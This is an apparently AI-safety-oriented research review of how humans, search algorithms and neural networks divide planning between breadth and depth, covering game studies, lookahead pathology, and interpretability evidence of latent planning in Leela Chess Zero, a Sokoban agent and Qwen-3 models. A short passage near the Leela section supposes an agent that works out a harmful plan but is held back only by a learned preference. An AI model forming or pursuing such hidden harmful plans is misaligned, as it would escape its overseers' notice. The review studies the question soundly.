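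van Opheusden and colleagues report no figure for breadth and did not test whether it changes with practice. Their analysis does contain one clue. Across the settings fitted to people, depth depended strongly on how soon the search stopped and only weakly on the pruning threshold. This suggests that experienced players look further ahead mainly because they search more, not because they consider fewer moves. Gobet's chess Masters showed a different pattern, examining no more positions than Class A players but half as many first moves. The two methods count "considered" moves so differently, however, that the results may not conflict. A chess player mentions a move only after noticing it, while the model gives every square at least a glance.

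Overlooked patterns also narrow the search, an effect the pruning threshold doesn't capture. If the model overlooks the pattern that completes a row of four, it may prune a move that wins immediately. People make the same mistake. Van Opheusden and colleagues used eye tracking to examine positions where people seemed to have missed a win or a necessary block. In most of these positions, the person had never looked at the crucial square, so they had overlooked the best move rather than considered and rejected it.

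### Pruning after a large loss

People also drop branches for reasons that have little to do with how the branches end. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), people moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and each move won or lost a known number of points. People started from a random box and had to earn as many points as possible in a set number of moves, between two and eight. A few moves brought a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group. The task was otherwise the same for all three groups.

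Someone in box 3 with three moves to make has eight possible sequences. One begins with the large loss, followed by a loss of 20 points and then a gain of 140. The best sequence without a large loss has two losses of 20 and one gain of 20.

| Size of the large loss | Total with the loss first | Best total without it | Cost of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 | −20 | 0 |
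| 100 | −100 − 20 + 140 = +20 | −20 | 40 |
| 70 | −70 − 20 + 140 = +50 | −20 | 70 |

Someone who stops searching at the large loss never finds the 140 points that follow it. Stopping there nearly halves the search, because four of the eight sequences begin with that loss. It loses no points in the first group but a substantial number in the others.

In the 140-point group, people reliably chose the sequence without the loss. When the loss was small enough that the sequence containing it gave the higher total, people could accept it in this three-move problem. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the higher total. A large loss therefore does not always end the search, but it seems to do so more often when people have more moves to plan.

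Huys and colleagues compared several models to rule out other explanations. A model that searched every sequence to the end matched 77% of choices. The fit improved when the search could stop at any step with some probability, counting everything beyond that step as zero. It improved again when the search had a separate probability of stopping at a large loss. Weighing losses more heavily than gains could not account for this stopping at large losses.

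A short calculation shows how this works. Let p be the probability of stopping at the large loss L, and suppose the search is otherwise complete. The sequence that starts with the loss then has an average value of

−L + (1 − p) × 120,

because −20 and +140 lie beyond it. This has to exceed −20 for the person to prefer the sequence. For a loss of 100, p must be below one third, and for a loss of 70, below about 0.58. A person who stops half the time would therefore avoid the loss of 100 and accept the loss of 70.

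So people in the 70-point group could accept more losses without pruning any less. Separate settings for each group did not improve the model, which suggests that people pruned about as much when it lowered their score as when it didn't. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex. Others see it as a sensible way to save effort, since a branch that opens with a large loss is usually a poor one. The two views are compatible if the reflex works well in most situations and people can't easily switch it off. Among people not diagnosed with depression, those with more symptoms of low mood pruned more.

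People in the experiment also made an error that pruning doesn't explain. From box 6, they could move to box 1 and lose 20 points, or to box 3 and gain 20. Box 1 is the better choice with two moves left, because the next move from there gains 140. With only one move left it is worse, yet people chose it about 40% of the time. The best model therefore included an attraction to boxes that had been rewarding before, regardless of how many moves were left. With this addition, it matched 91% of choices. So a move towards a distant reward can look like planning even when it comes partly from habit.

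Low probability can trigger pruning, as large losses can. In a three-step task from *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025), 57 younger and 50 older adults tended to drop branches that were unlikely to occur, which was an efficient strategy there.

### Games people have never played

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models how beginners choose moves when they know the rules but, unlike experienced players, haven't learned what to look for. The study used 121 games, created by changing the board, the rules for moving or the conditions for winning in games like tic-tac-toe. The model of a novice evaluates every available move but looks only one step ahead. It scores each resulting board by how far the move advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, and usually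 picks a high-scoring move.

In one experiment, 302 people played 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe, each game only once. Collins and colleagues compared the novice model with an expert model that is based on the four-in-a-row research and searches about five steps ahead. On average, the novice model gave people's actual moves a probability about 1.7 times higher than the expert model did, and it described play best in 37 of the 41 games. It did worse on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on unusual games in which completing a line loses. Late in a game, models with deeper search did about as well as the novice model, possibly because looking ahead is easier when there are fewer moves to consider.

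The expert model also has a more sophisticated evaluation, so this comparison doesn't isolate depth. In a more informative second experiment, Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to predict, before playing, how often the first player would win and how often the game would be drawn. The novice model explained 81% of the variation between games, about as much as any model could, given how much people disagreed. The expert model explained 65%. The researchers then changed one feature of the novice model at a time, and deeper search made its predictions worse.

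For these predictions, the model plays about six imaginary games against itself and counts the results. Each game can run to the end, even though the model chooses each move by looking one step ahead. A person can therefore imagine a long sequence of events without having planned it, so the length of the sequence alone does not establish how deeply they search.

Four-in-a-row players had an estimated search depth of about 5 even in their first session, while Collins and colleagues' novices appear to look one step ahead. This gap of about four plies does not measure how much people learn in a session, because the first-session figure averages over many games, the two models evaluate positions differently, and van Opheusden and colleagues' method tends to give high depth estimates. The studies do agree that people search less deeply when a game is unfamiliar. However, Collins and colleagues'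 games were all variations on a familiar type, so nobody knows whether this would hold for a completely new kind of game.

### When people decide to plan

Searching takes time and effort, so a good planner should search most where it is most likely to improve the decision. Researchers have tested this with tasks that make people's searches visible. In one task, people choose a route of three moves through a network of locations with hidden rewards. They can click on a location to reveal its reward, but must wait three seconds each time. The task has only eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion orders in which to explore them, so the final choice reveals little about the search that led to it.

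People's clicks changed with the layout of the rewards. When large gains and losses could appear anywhere, people mostly extended whichever route looked best so far. In a version with four separate paths of five steps, they searched broadly when all the large values were on the first step, checking the start of several paths before following any of them. When the large values were on the last step, they searched deeply, following one path to the end before trying another. But when they could click anywhere, they still preferred to work forwards from the start, even where working backwards would have been just as good. Clicking may encourage people to search in a more orderly way than they do in their heads.

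Chess players adjust the amount of search in a similar way. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million online games with a chess program called Stockfish. For each position they found the move it would choose after looking one ply ahead and the best move it could find by looking about 15 plies ahead. The benefit of thinking is the difference between the two moves in the chance of winning:

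benefit = U(deep move) − U(shallow move),

with both values taken from the deep search. If the two searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit, so part of their skill may be knowing when to search. Players also thought longer when the shallow move was best but the alternatives were uncertain, which makes sense because they couldn't know in advance that thinking longer wouldn't change their choice. Thinking time doesn't show whether players considered more moves, followed one further, or checked a line they had already worked out.

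By contrast, unpredictability reduces how much people plan. Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, asked 300 people to choose a path down a tree of treasure chests labelled with points. For one group, some labels were meaningless. For another, the points in later rows could change during the game. For the third, the game sometimes sent people left when they had chosen right. In all three groups, people spent less time thinking before their first choice as the game became less predictable. The time fell by between a third and a half from the most predictable version to the least.

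Lei and colleagues then asked what people had cut back on. In one set of models, people looked fewer steps ahead. In another, they looked equally far but chose less precisely between the options. These models set the probability of going left at

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × D)),

where D is how much better the left side looks and β is the person's sensitivity to the difference. They also allow for occasional random choices, which the formula leaves out. If the left side looks 2 points better, a person with β = 1 chooses it 88% of the time, but a person with β = 0.25 does so only 62% of the time. The models with a fixed depth and a falling β fitted best. They also fitted better when they treated the future as certain, without averaging over what might happen. People even continued to favour higher labels when the labels carried no information.

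Other experiments have found that people do change their depth. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe one in which people traced the most rewarding path through a pattern of discs scrolling down a screen. They preferred to look less far ahead or update their plans less often, rather than calculate less precisely. In *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments* (2025), people planned fewer steps at the start when changing the plan later would be expensive. One possible reason for the difference is that the scrolling discs put people under time pressure, while Lei and colleagues' participants could take as long as they liked. If so, a lack of time shortens the search, while an uncertain future makes people care less about its result, an effect that a study measuring only depth would miss.

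## How should a planner with limited computation divide its search?

In a simple mathematical model of planning, a planner usually does best by considering about two options at each step and looking as far ahead as possible. Considering many options works better only when good outcomes are rare and the planner can examine few situations. But the model assumes that the planner judges distant situations as accurately as near ones and has no opponent. When those assumptions fail, or when time runs out during a search, looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions.

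### The breadth-depth dilemma

*Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe, 2021) studies a planner facing a tree too large to search completely. Each node is worth +1 with probability p and −p/(1 − p) otherwise, so a path chosen blindly is worth zero on average. The planner has a fixed number of samples, each revealing the value of one node, and must place them all before seeing any results. It then takes the path with the highest total, counting unexamined nodes as zero.

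Suppose the planner examines b options at every node. Let P(d) be the probability that the tree contains a path of d steps on which every node is good. A particular first option starts such a path if it is good and an all-good path of d − 1 steps continues from it, which has probability p × P(d − 1). There is no such path if all b options fail, so

P(d) = 1 − (1 − p × P(d − 1))ᵇ, with P(0) = 1.

If each node has two options (b = 2) and each option has a 0.5 chance of being good (p = 0.5), the probability that an all-good path exists is 0.75 for one step, 0.61 for two and 0.52 for three, and it falls towards zero as paths get longer. With three options per node, it levels off at about 0.76. The probability levels off above zero only if p × b is greater than 1, so when good nodes are rare, a planner needs many options per node to find a very long all-good path.

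However, the planner only needs a path with a high total, not a perfect one. A similar recursion gives the average total of the best path. With p = 0.5 and 14 samples, four ways of searching compare as follows:

| Where the samples go | Steps ahead | Average total of the best path |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 14 | 0 |
| 14 options for the first step | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two lines that never branch | 7 | 1.47 |
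| Two options at every node | 3 | 1.95 |

A single line of steps has an average value of zero because the planner has no alternative to compare it with. Spreading the samples over 14 first steps almost guarantees a good one, but a single step can't be worth more than 1. If the planner considers two options at every node, it can choose three times.

Two options per node remained best at p = 0.5 for every number of samples that Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe tried. More than two were best mainly when p was below 0.1 or the planner had fewer than 10 samples. When p and the number of samples were both very low, the planner did best to use all its samples on the first step. A planner that always used two options lost at most about 40% of the achievable total, and its losses were large only when good nodes were rare and it had few samples. No strategy finds much under those conditions, so the absolute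 loss is small. A planner that always used 20 options lost 40% or more across much of the range.

In the published version of the paper, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022) also let the planner change the number of options partway down the tree. The best approach was usually to pick about two first steps and follow each with almost no branching. For example, a planner with 1,022 samples that examines two options at every node looks nine steps ahead, so its total can't exceed 9. With the same number of samples, a planner can follow two lines that never branch for 511 steps each, and the better line's total is about 12.8 on average.

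### How much depends on the assumptions

One should be careful with this result because few real plans resemble the 511 independent coin tosses in the last example. In that example, each additional node makes a line's total more variable, and the planner benefits because it can pick the better line.

Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that adding up rewards along a path favours depth. To reduce this bias, they multiplied a reward l steps ahead by γˡ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. This limits the useful depth to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and two for γ = 0.5. Considering about two options per node was still best when γ was above 0.9, but the best number was much larger when γ was well below 0.9. So the advice to search deeply applies only if distant outcomes matter to the planner.

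The model also assumes that every node's value is independent of its neighbours' values. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote expect depth to do even better if options at the same node tend to be similar, because a planner could then learn about all of them from a few, but they did not test this. Similarity between successive steps on a path might instead make depth less useful, since the first step would already reveal much about the later ones. Independence also means that accepting a setback never makes a later gain possible. Harmful instrumental strategies often depend on such setbacks, so the model doesn't show how a planner would best find them.

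Most planners also get some feedback while they search. The 2021 paper predicts in one passage that feedback will favour depth, because the planner can drop poor branches early, and in another that it will somewhat favour breadth. The 2022 version keeps only the second prediction.

The prediction of more breadth is based on an earlier study of one-step choices. Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, considered a planner choosing among options with unknown chances of success, where each sample is one trial of one option. "Depth" here means testing the same option repeatedly, not looking further ahead. The trade-off also matters for lookahead, because a planner with unreliable leaf evaluations has to decide whether to evaluate the same situation again or evaluate a different one.

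If an option's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a planner with up to five samples should use each one to test a different option. With more samples, the best number of options to test soon becomes roughly the square root of the number of samples. A planner with 100 samples should test only 10 options, 10 times each. The switch from testing each option once to testing fewer options repeatedly comes at about three samples when most options are good and at about 10 when most are poor. People come close to this policy, according to *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*.

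Moreno-Bote and colleagues then let the planner see results between rounds of testing. The best strategy was now to start with more options and continue only with the most promising. This partly supports the idea that feedback favours breadth, although nobody has shown that the same holds for a tree with many steps. Feedback also made only a small difference to reward, since the square-root rule without it came within 9% of the best strategy with it.

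### When the planner's predictions are wrong

In the tree model, a sample reveals the true value of a node however far away it is. Real planners have to predict the results of their actions, and their errors accumulate. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, and one error makes every later step wrong, a six-step prediction is right 74% of the time and a 20-step prediction only 36% of the time.

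*HaM-World* (2026) varied how far ahead a planner looked while keeping the same *world model*, a neural network trained to predict the results of actions. The best distance was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than with the usual six steps, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. Prediction errors may not explain the whole decline, because the planner had to cover longer sequences of actions with the same number of samples.

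This planner replanned after every real observation, so it had little need for accurate predictions 20 steps ahead. A planner could also vary its depth with the situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns where a model's errors accumulate and looks fewer steps ahead there. This made learning considerably more efficient.

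Looking further ahead can do harm even when errors don't accumulate from step to step. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) traces one such problem to overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in limited data for real patterns. A planner might estimate from a few observations where each action leads, then pick the policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, that looks best. If it considers only immediate rewards, and knows what they are, only one policy can look best. The further ahead it looks, the more policies could look best depending on the data, so the more likely it is to pick one that looks good by accident. With 10 situations and two actions, the number of policies that could look best grows from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible.

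Jiang and colleagues used the discount factor as their measure of how far ahead a planner looks. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss compared with the best policy is no more than

R(g − γ) / ((1 − g)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n).

Here g is the task's true discount factor and γ is the one the planner uses. R is the largest possible reward per step, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and N is the number of policies that could look best. The planner has seen each action n times in each situation. The part before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which disappears as γ approaches g. The rest is the loss from relying on limited data, which increases with γ and decreases with n. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, but it suggests that a planner should look further ahead as it gets more data.

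In an experiment on 1,000 randomly generated problems with a true discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99 on average, and it rose as the data increased from 5 to 50 short runs.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when computation was limited instead of data. They tested UCT, a search method that simulates many sequences of actions and returns more often to those that have gone well. The task was for a robot to explore a map and collect rocks. The simulator was accurate, but UCT could try only a small share of the possible sequences. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. So a planner with little computing power may choose better by not looking as far ahead, even if its predictions are correct.

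A planner with an accurate model sometimes loses very little by using a short horizon. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identified features of a task's rewards, and of how one situation leads to another, that limit this loss.

### Games in which deeper search chooses worse

Dana Nau proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) that in an infinite class of two-player games, deeper minimax search makes the choice of move more and more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. This effect is now known as *lookahead pathology*.

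In the simplest of these games, a player who has a real choice always has one winning move and one losing move. Suppose a leaf evaluation labels each position as won or lost and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A player who searches one ply then chooses correctly 90% of the time. Searching deeper with minimax lowers this to 86% at two plies, 83% at three, 77% at four and 73% at five. As depth increases, accuracy approaches the 50% expected from choosing at random.

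Deeper search produces more leaves and therefore more errors, and minimax can carry a single error up the tree. When the player must move in a lost position, one leaf wrongly labelled as won makes the whole position look won. Nau showed that as the search deepens, all the moves at a decision point eventually tend to receive the same value, so the player has to pick one at random.

Nau noted that chess and checkers did not seem to be affected, and programs for these games play better when they search deeper. One explanation is that the proof makes unrealistic assumptions about errors. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) showed that the effect disappears in a model that treats errors more appropriately, where positions have real-valued scores rather than just being won or lost.

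Lookahead pathology also occurs outside artificial games. *Thinking Too Much* studies it in route finding on maps from commercial computer games, where there is no opponent. Thirty years after the original proof, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues still described it as an open question which combinations of factors matter most (*When is it better not to look ahead?*, 2010). The pathology is therefore a reason not to assume that extra depth always helps, but it is weak evidence that extra depth would harm any particular AI agent.

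### Narrow traps

A planner that follows only a few lines can also miss a danger close to the start. Against an opponent, it can lose the game by overlooking a single reply, whereas in the tree model the worst result of overlooking an option is a missed opportunity.

Suppose a move allows 30 replies. One of them wins for the opponent, and the other 29 leave the planner with an 80% chance of winning. Minimax gives the move a value of zero, because the opponent will choose the winning reply. But a planner that tries replies at random and averages the results gets about 77%, so it would prefer this move to a safe one with a 60% chance of winning. If the opponent has to find two winning moves in a row, each among 30 options, a random continuation includes both only about once in 900 attempts.

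UCT does better than random sampling because it gradually concentrates on the opponent's best replies, but it can do so too slowly. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) found that such traps are common in chess, even in games between grandmasters, but unlikely in Go. In chess, UCT missed traps that minimax search found, and it spent much of its time searching far deeper than necessary. The paper suggested that this helps explain why UCT had done well in Go while minimax still dominated in chess.

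How a planner should divide its search depends on whether missing one option can be disastrous. If it can, the planner should check every option for a few steps before following any of them far.

### Iterative deepening

*Iterative deepening* is a standard way to divide a limited search. The planner searches all its options one step ahead, then starts again and searches two steps ahead, then three, and so on. If it runs out of time, it uses the decision from the last search it completed. Repeating the early searches adds little computation when there are many options. With 30 options at every step, the shallower searches add only about 3% to the number of end points, but with two options they nearly double it.

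Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, shows how an agent that asks questions before making a decision can choose a poor plan if it looks too few questions ahead. In one task, the correct answer depends on whether two hidden bits match, but there are two pairs of bits and the agent doesn't know which pair counts. It can ask which pair counts and then look at both bits in that pair. If the agent earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.03 for each question, this plan has an expected score of 0.91. An agent that looks only two questions ahead finds no benefit in asking which pair counts, because it could then look at only one bit. The best plan it can find is to check one pair without knowing whether it is the right one, which has an expected score of 0.44.

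Depth helps on this task. But Sengupta also tested agents on a larger task with 51 possible questions, where they could ask seven before answering. When agents could consider at most 32,768 combinations of questions and answers per decision, one that searched two questions ahead was right 99.5% of the time, while one that tried to search three ahead was right only 61.5% of the time.

The deeper search had first worked out the best choice one step ahead, then gone straight to three steps. It reached the limit before it had fully analysed a single question at that depth, so it fell back on the one-step choice. With iterative deepening, it kept the completed two-step decision instead, and its accuracy rose to 99.5%. The agent had done worse before because it spent its computation on a search it couldn't finish and had a poor fallback, not because the extra depth was harmful in itself.

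The order in which an agent examines its options can matter as much as how far ahead it looks. In a noisier version of the task, the most useful first question again shows where to look, so it appears nearly worthless in a two-step search. When Sengupta's agent ordered its three-step search by the two-step results, it left this question until last and often ran out of computation before reaching it. It scored 0.040 on average, compared with 0.028 for the two-step search. Ordering the questions by how much they would reveal about the hidden cause of the answers, instead of about the final answer alone, raised the score to 0.061, compared with 0.065 for a three-step search with unlimited computation.

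Sengupta proved that an interrupted search with iterative deepening never throws away a decision it has completed at a shallower depth. The proof concerns the planner's own estimates, so it doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Even with a perfect model and enough time to finish, a search can do worse by looking further ahead. In one constructed example, an agent may ask four questions without penalty and plans again after each answer. Looking two questions ahead at every step leads to the right answer in all cases, while looking three ahead gets 1 case in 29 wrong. The deeper search chooses the best plan for three questions, but the first question in that plan isn't always the best one to start with when four are allowed.

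All of these tasks are artificial, and other researchers designed the 51-question task to expose the weaknesses of myopic planners, so the results don't show how often extra depth helps or hurts in practice. On nine real datasets, looking three questions ahead instead of two improved the average score by only 0.01, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

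## How far and how widely do neural networks look ahead internally?

Some neural networks look several steps ahead without running a search program or writing anything down. Researchers have found evidence of lookahead up to seven plies deep in a chess network, and of complete planned routes in a network that plays a box-pushing game. Language models have looked seven or eight steps ahead on an artificial path-finding task, but in ordinary text they seem to plan only a few words ahead. Much less is known about breadth. Some of these networks consider more than one option, but none of the studies measures how many.

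The planners in the previous section had a search tree that a programmer could print out, but a neural network has no such record. It turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called its *activations*. One trip through all the layers is a *forward pass*. *Latent planning* is planning that takes place in the activations instead of in written text, so researchers have to look for it there.

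### Probing, patching and ablation

*Probing* tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to predict that information from the activations alone, for example a chess network's move after next. If the probe succeeds, the activations probably contain the information, although a powerful probe might have computed the answer itself. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

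A probe that reliably decodes information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many numbers ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on an input and on a slightly altered version, then copy one activation from the altered run into the original run. If the output changes, it depended on something in that activation. The result is informative only if the alteration is well chosen. To study lookahead in chess, for example, researchers need a small change to the board that affects the best move for reasons that a player who doesn't look far ahead would miss.

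*Ablation* removes part of the network, usually by setting some of its numbers to zero. If the output gets worse, that suggests the network relied on that part. But removing almost any part can make the output worse, so a convincing experiment also removes other parts for comparison.

Patching and ablation can miss a computation that is spread over many parts of the network, so they may understate how far the network looks ahead. Probing may overstate it. With all three methods, researchers also find only what they thought to look for.

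### Lookahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. It normally combines the network with a tree search similar to UCT. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the part of the network that proposes moves. This part takes one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see where on the board it stores information.

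Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning first move. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve, since these might not need lookahead, and those that Leela got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move before it chooses the knight move.

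Patching showed that the square where the third ply lands, h4 in this example, was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's square and the square altered on the board, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

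The researchers also found an *attention head*, a component that passes information between squares, which often carried information from the square of the third ply back to the square of the first. The head uses a single number for each pair of squares. Setting the number for this pair to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third ply would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

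The agreement of three different methods is strong evidence that Leela's choice in these puzzles depends on a line at least three plies long. It is weak evidence about ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles likely to require lookahead. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the first move was a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers also followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares it with other lines.

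*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for later moves and for alternative lines. Probes could still identify the move on the fifth ply and, much less accurately, the seventh. Patching the square of the fifth-ply move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong when the opponent had just captured the piece that moved on the third ply, and weak when the fifth ply captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The attention head that carried information back from the third ply also did so from the fifth, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different depths.

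Probing and patching can give different results, as they did for the opponent's moves. Probes could read these moves from Leela's activations, but patching the moves' squares had little direct effect when they differed from the squares of Leela's own moves. Leela may use this information in a way that patching doesn't detect, or may not need it in these puzzles.

Cruz studied breadth using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, one starting line A and the other line B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the square of the third ply in line B often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of line A, and vice versa. So Leela's choice between the two moves seems to depend on what happens later in both lines. The experiment covered only two lines of three plies each per puzzle, so it doesn't show how many lines Leela can compare, or whether it compares any at a depth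 of seven.

Leela's depth cannot be compared with the figures for Gobet's chess Masters, because Cruz's seven plies are the furthest ahead that a probe found any trace of a forced line, in puzzles chosen because they had a forced line. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether Leela truly plans or has learned very sophisticated patterns.

### When a network sees the right move and plays another

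In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela sometimes works out the winning line but plays a different move. For each layer, they read off the move Leela would choose if its computation stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

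Lookahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third ply was again unusually important, and a probe could predict the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The same network also outputs an estimated chance of winning, which was higher after the correct move than after Leela's choice in 97% of cases.

The forgetting appears to come from a bias towards safe moves. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They tested this explanation by *steering* the network, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations to change its behaviour. When steered to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7%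 of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although Leela failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before.

Leela's training did not directly teach this mistake. The network learns to imitate the results of a tree search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search put 93% of its effort into the correct move, so training would have rewarded that move if these positions had come up. The behavior probably helps in ordinary games, but Leela also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong.

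A network can therefore look further ahead than its choices show. Anyone who judged Leela only by its moves would underestimate how far ahead it looks in these puzzles. A similar gap could matter for safety if an agent worked out a harmful plan but a learned preference kept it from acting on the plan. The plan would stay out of its behaviour only as long as the preference held. Nobody has shown such a gap for harmful plans, and "safe play" in Leela's case means only caution in chess.

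### Routes in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers did not give it a search procedure or an explicit model of what its moves would do. The agent has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

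Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. When these predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they were not simply computing the puzzle's solution themselves.

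The researchers then changed the agent's plans to test whether its behaviour would change too. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added activations representing "never" to squares on the short route, and activations for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random changes of similar size |
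|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28% to 34% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4% to 32% |

The percentages show how often the agent solved the level by the long route. This evidence is more convincing than probing alone because the agent carried out, often over many moves, a plan that the researchers had written into its activations.

The agent appears to build several routes at once, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It sometimes starts with an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one because a wall blocks the first. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, in which two searches start from opposite ends and meet in the middle. Such a search can look far ahead with little computation. With four options at every step and a goal ten steps away, a forward search has about a million end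 points, while two searches of five steps each have 2,048 in total. The method works in Sokoban because the boxes' destinations are given, whereas a chess player usually has no particular final position to work back from.

The comparison with bidirectional search relies on examples that the researchers inspected by eye, so it is less certain than the results of the interventions. When they made the agent stand still for five moves at the start, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the plans that the probes read became steadily more accurate. They also examined the agent at 50 points early in its training and found that the better the probes could read its plans, the more additional levels it could solve when given time to think. One would expect this correlation if the agent uses the extra time to plan, but it doesn't prove that the agent does so.

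Bush and colleagues don't report how many steps ahead the agent plans or how many routes it considers. Their probes predict what the agent will do at any time before the level ends, so the plan has no fixed depth.

### What counts as planning in a language model?

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, using one forward pass for each. Developers first train it to predict the next token, but some tokens are hard to get right without knowing what comes later. For example, a writer who starts a sentence with "She is an" has usually already chosen a noun that begins with a vowel.

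Hanna and Ameisen built a test for latent planning, which they define by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. By this definition, a model that represents "Austin" early in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" isn't planning, because it would have written "is" in any case.

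Researchers studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers found activations that represented the planned noun. Removing them made the larger models less likely to write "an", and making them five times stronger helped when a model had failed to write it. Neither change made much difference when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is more common and the models write it by default.

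Hanna and Ameisen say that the models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where they must work out the number before choosing between "is" and "are". This is their reply to the possible objection that the model chooses "an accountant" as a single unit.

In these examples the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects. The models did much worse over longer distances. When steered towards a new rhyme at the start of a line of verse, the largest model ended the line with that rhyme about 40% of the time. However, it didn't adapt the earlier words to the new rhyme, and they suited it no better than the original words did. In ordinary prose, larger models sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night", but rarely planned several tokens ahead.

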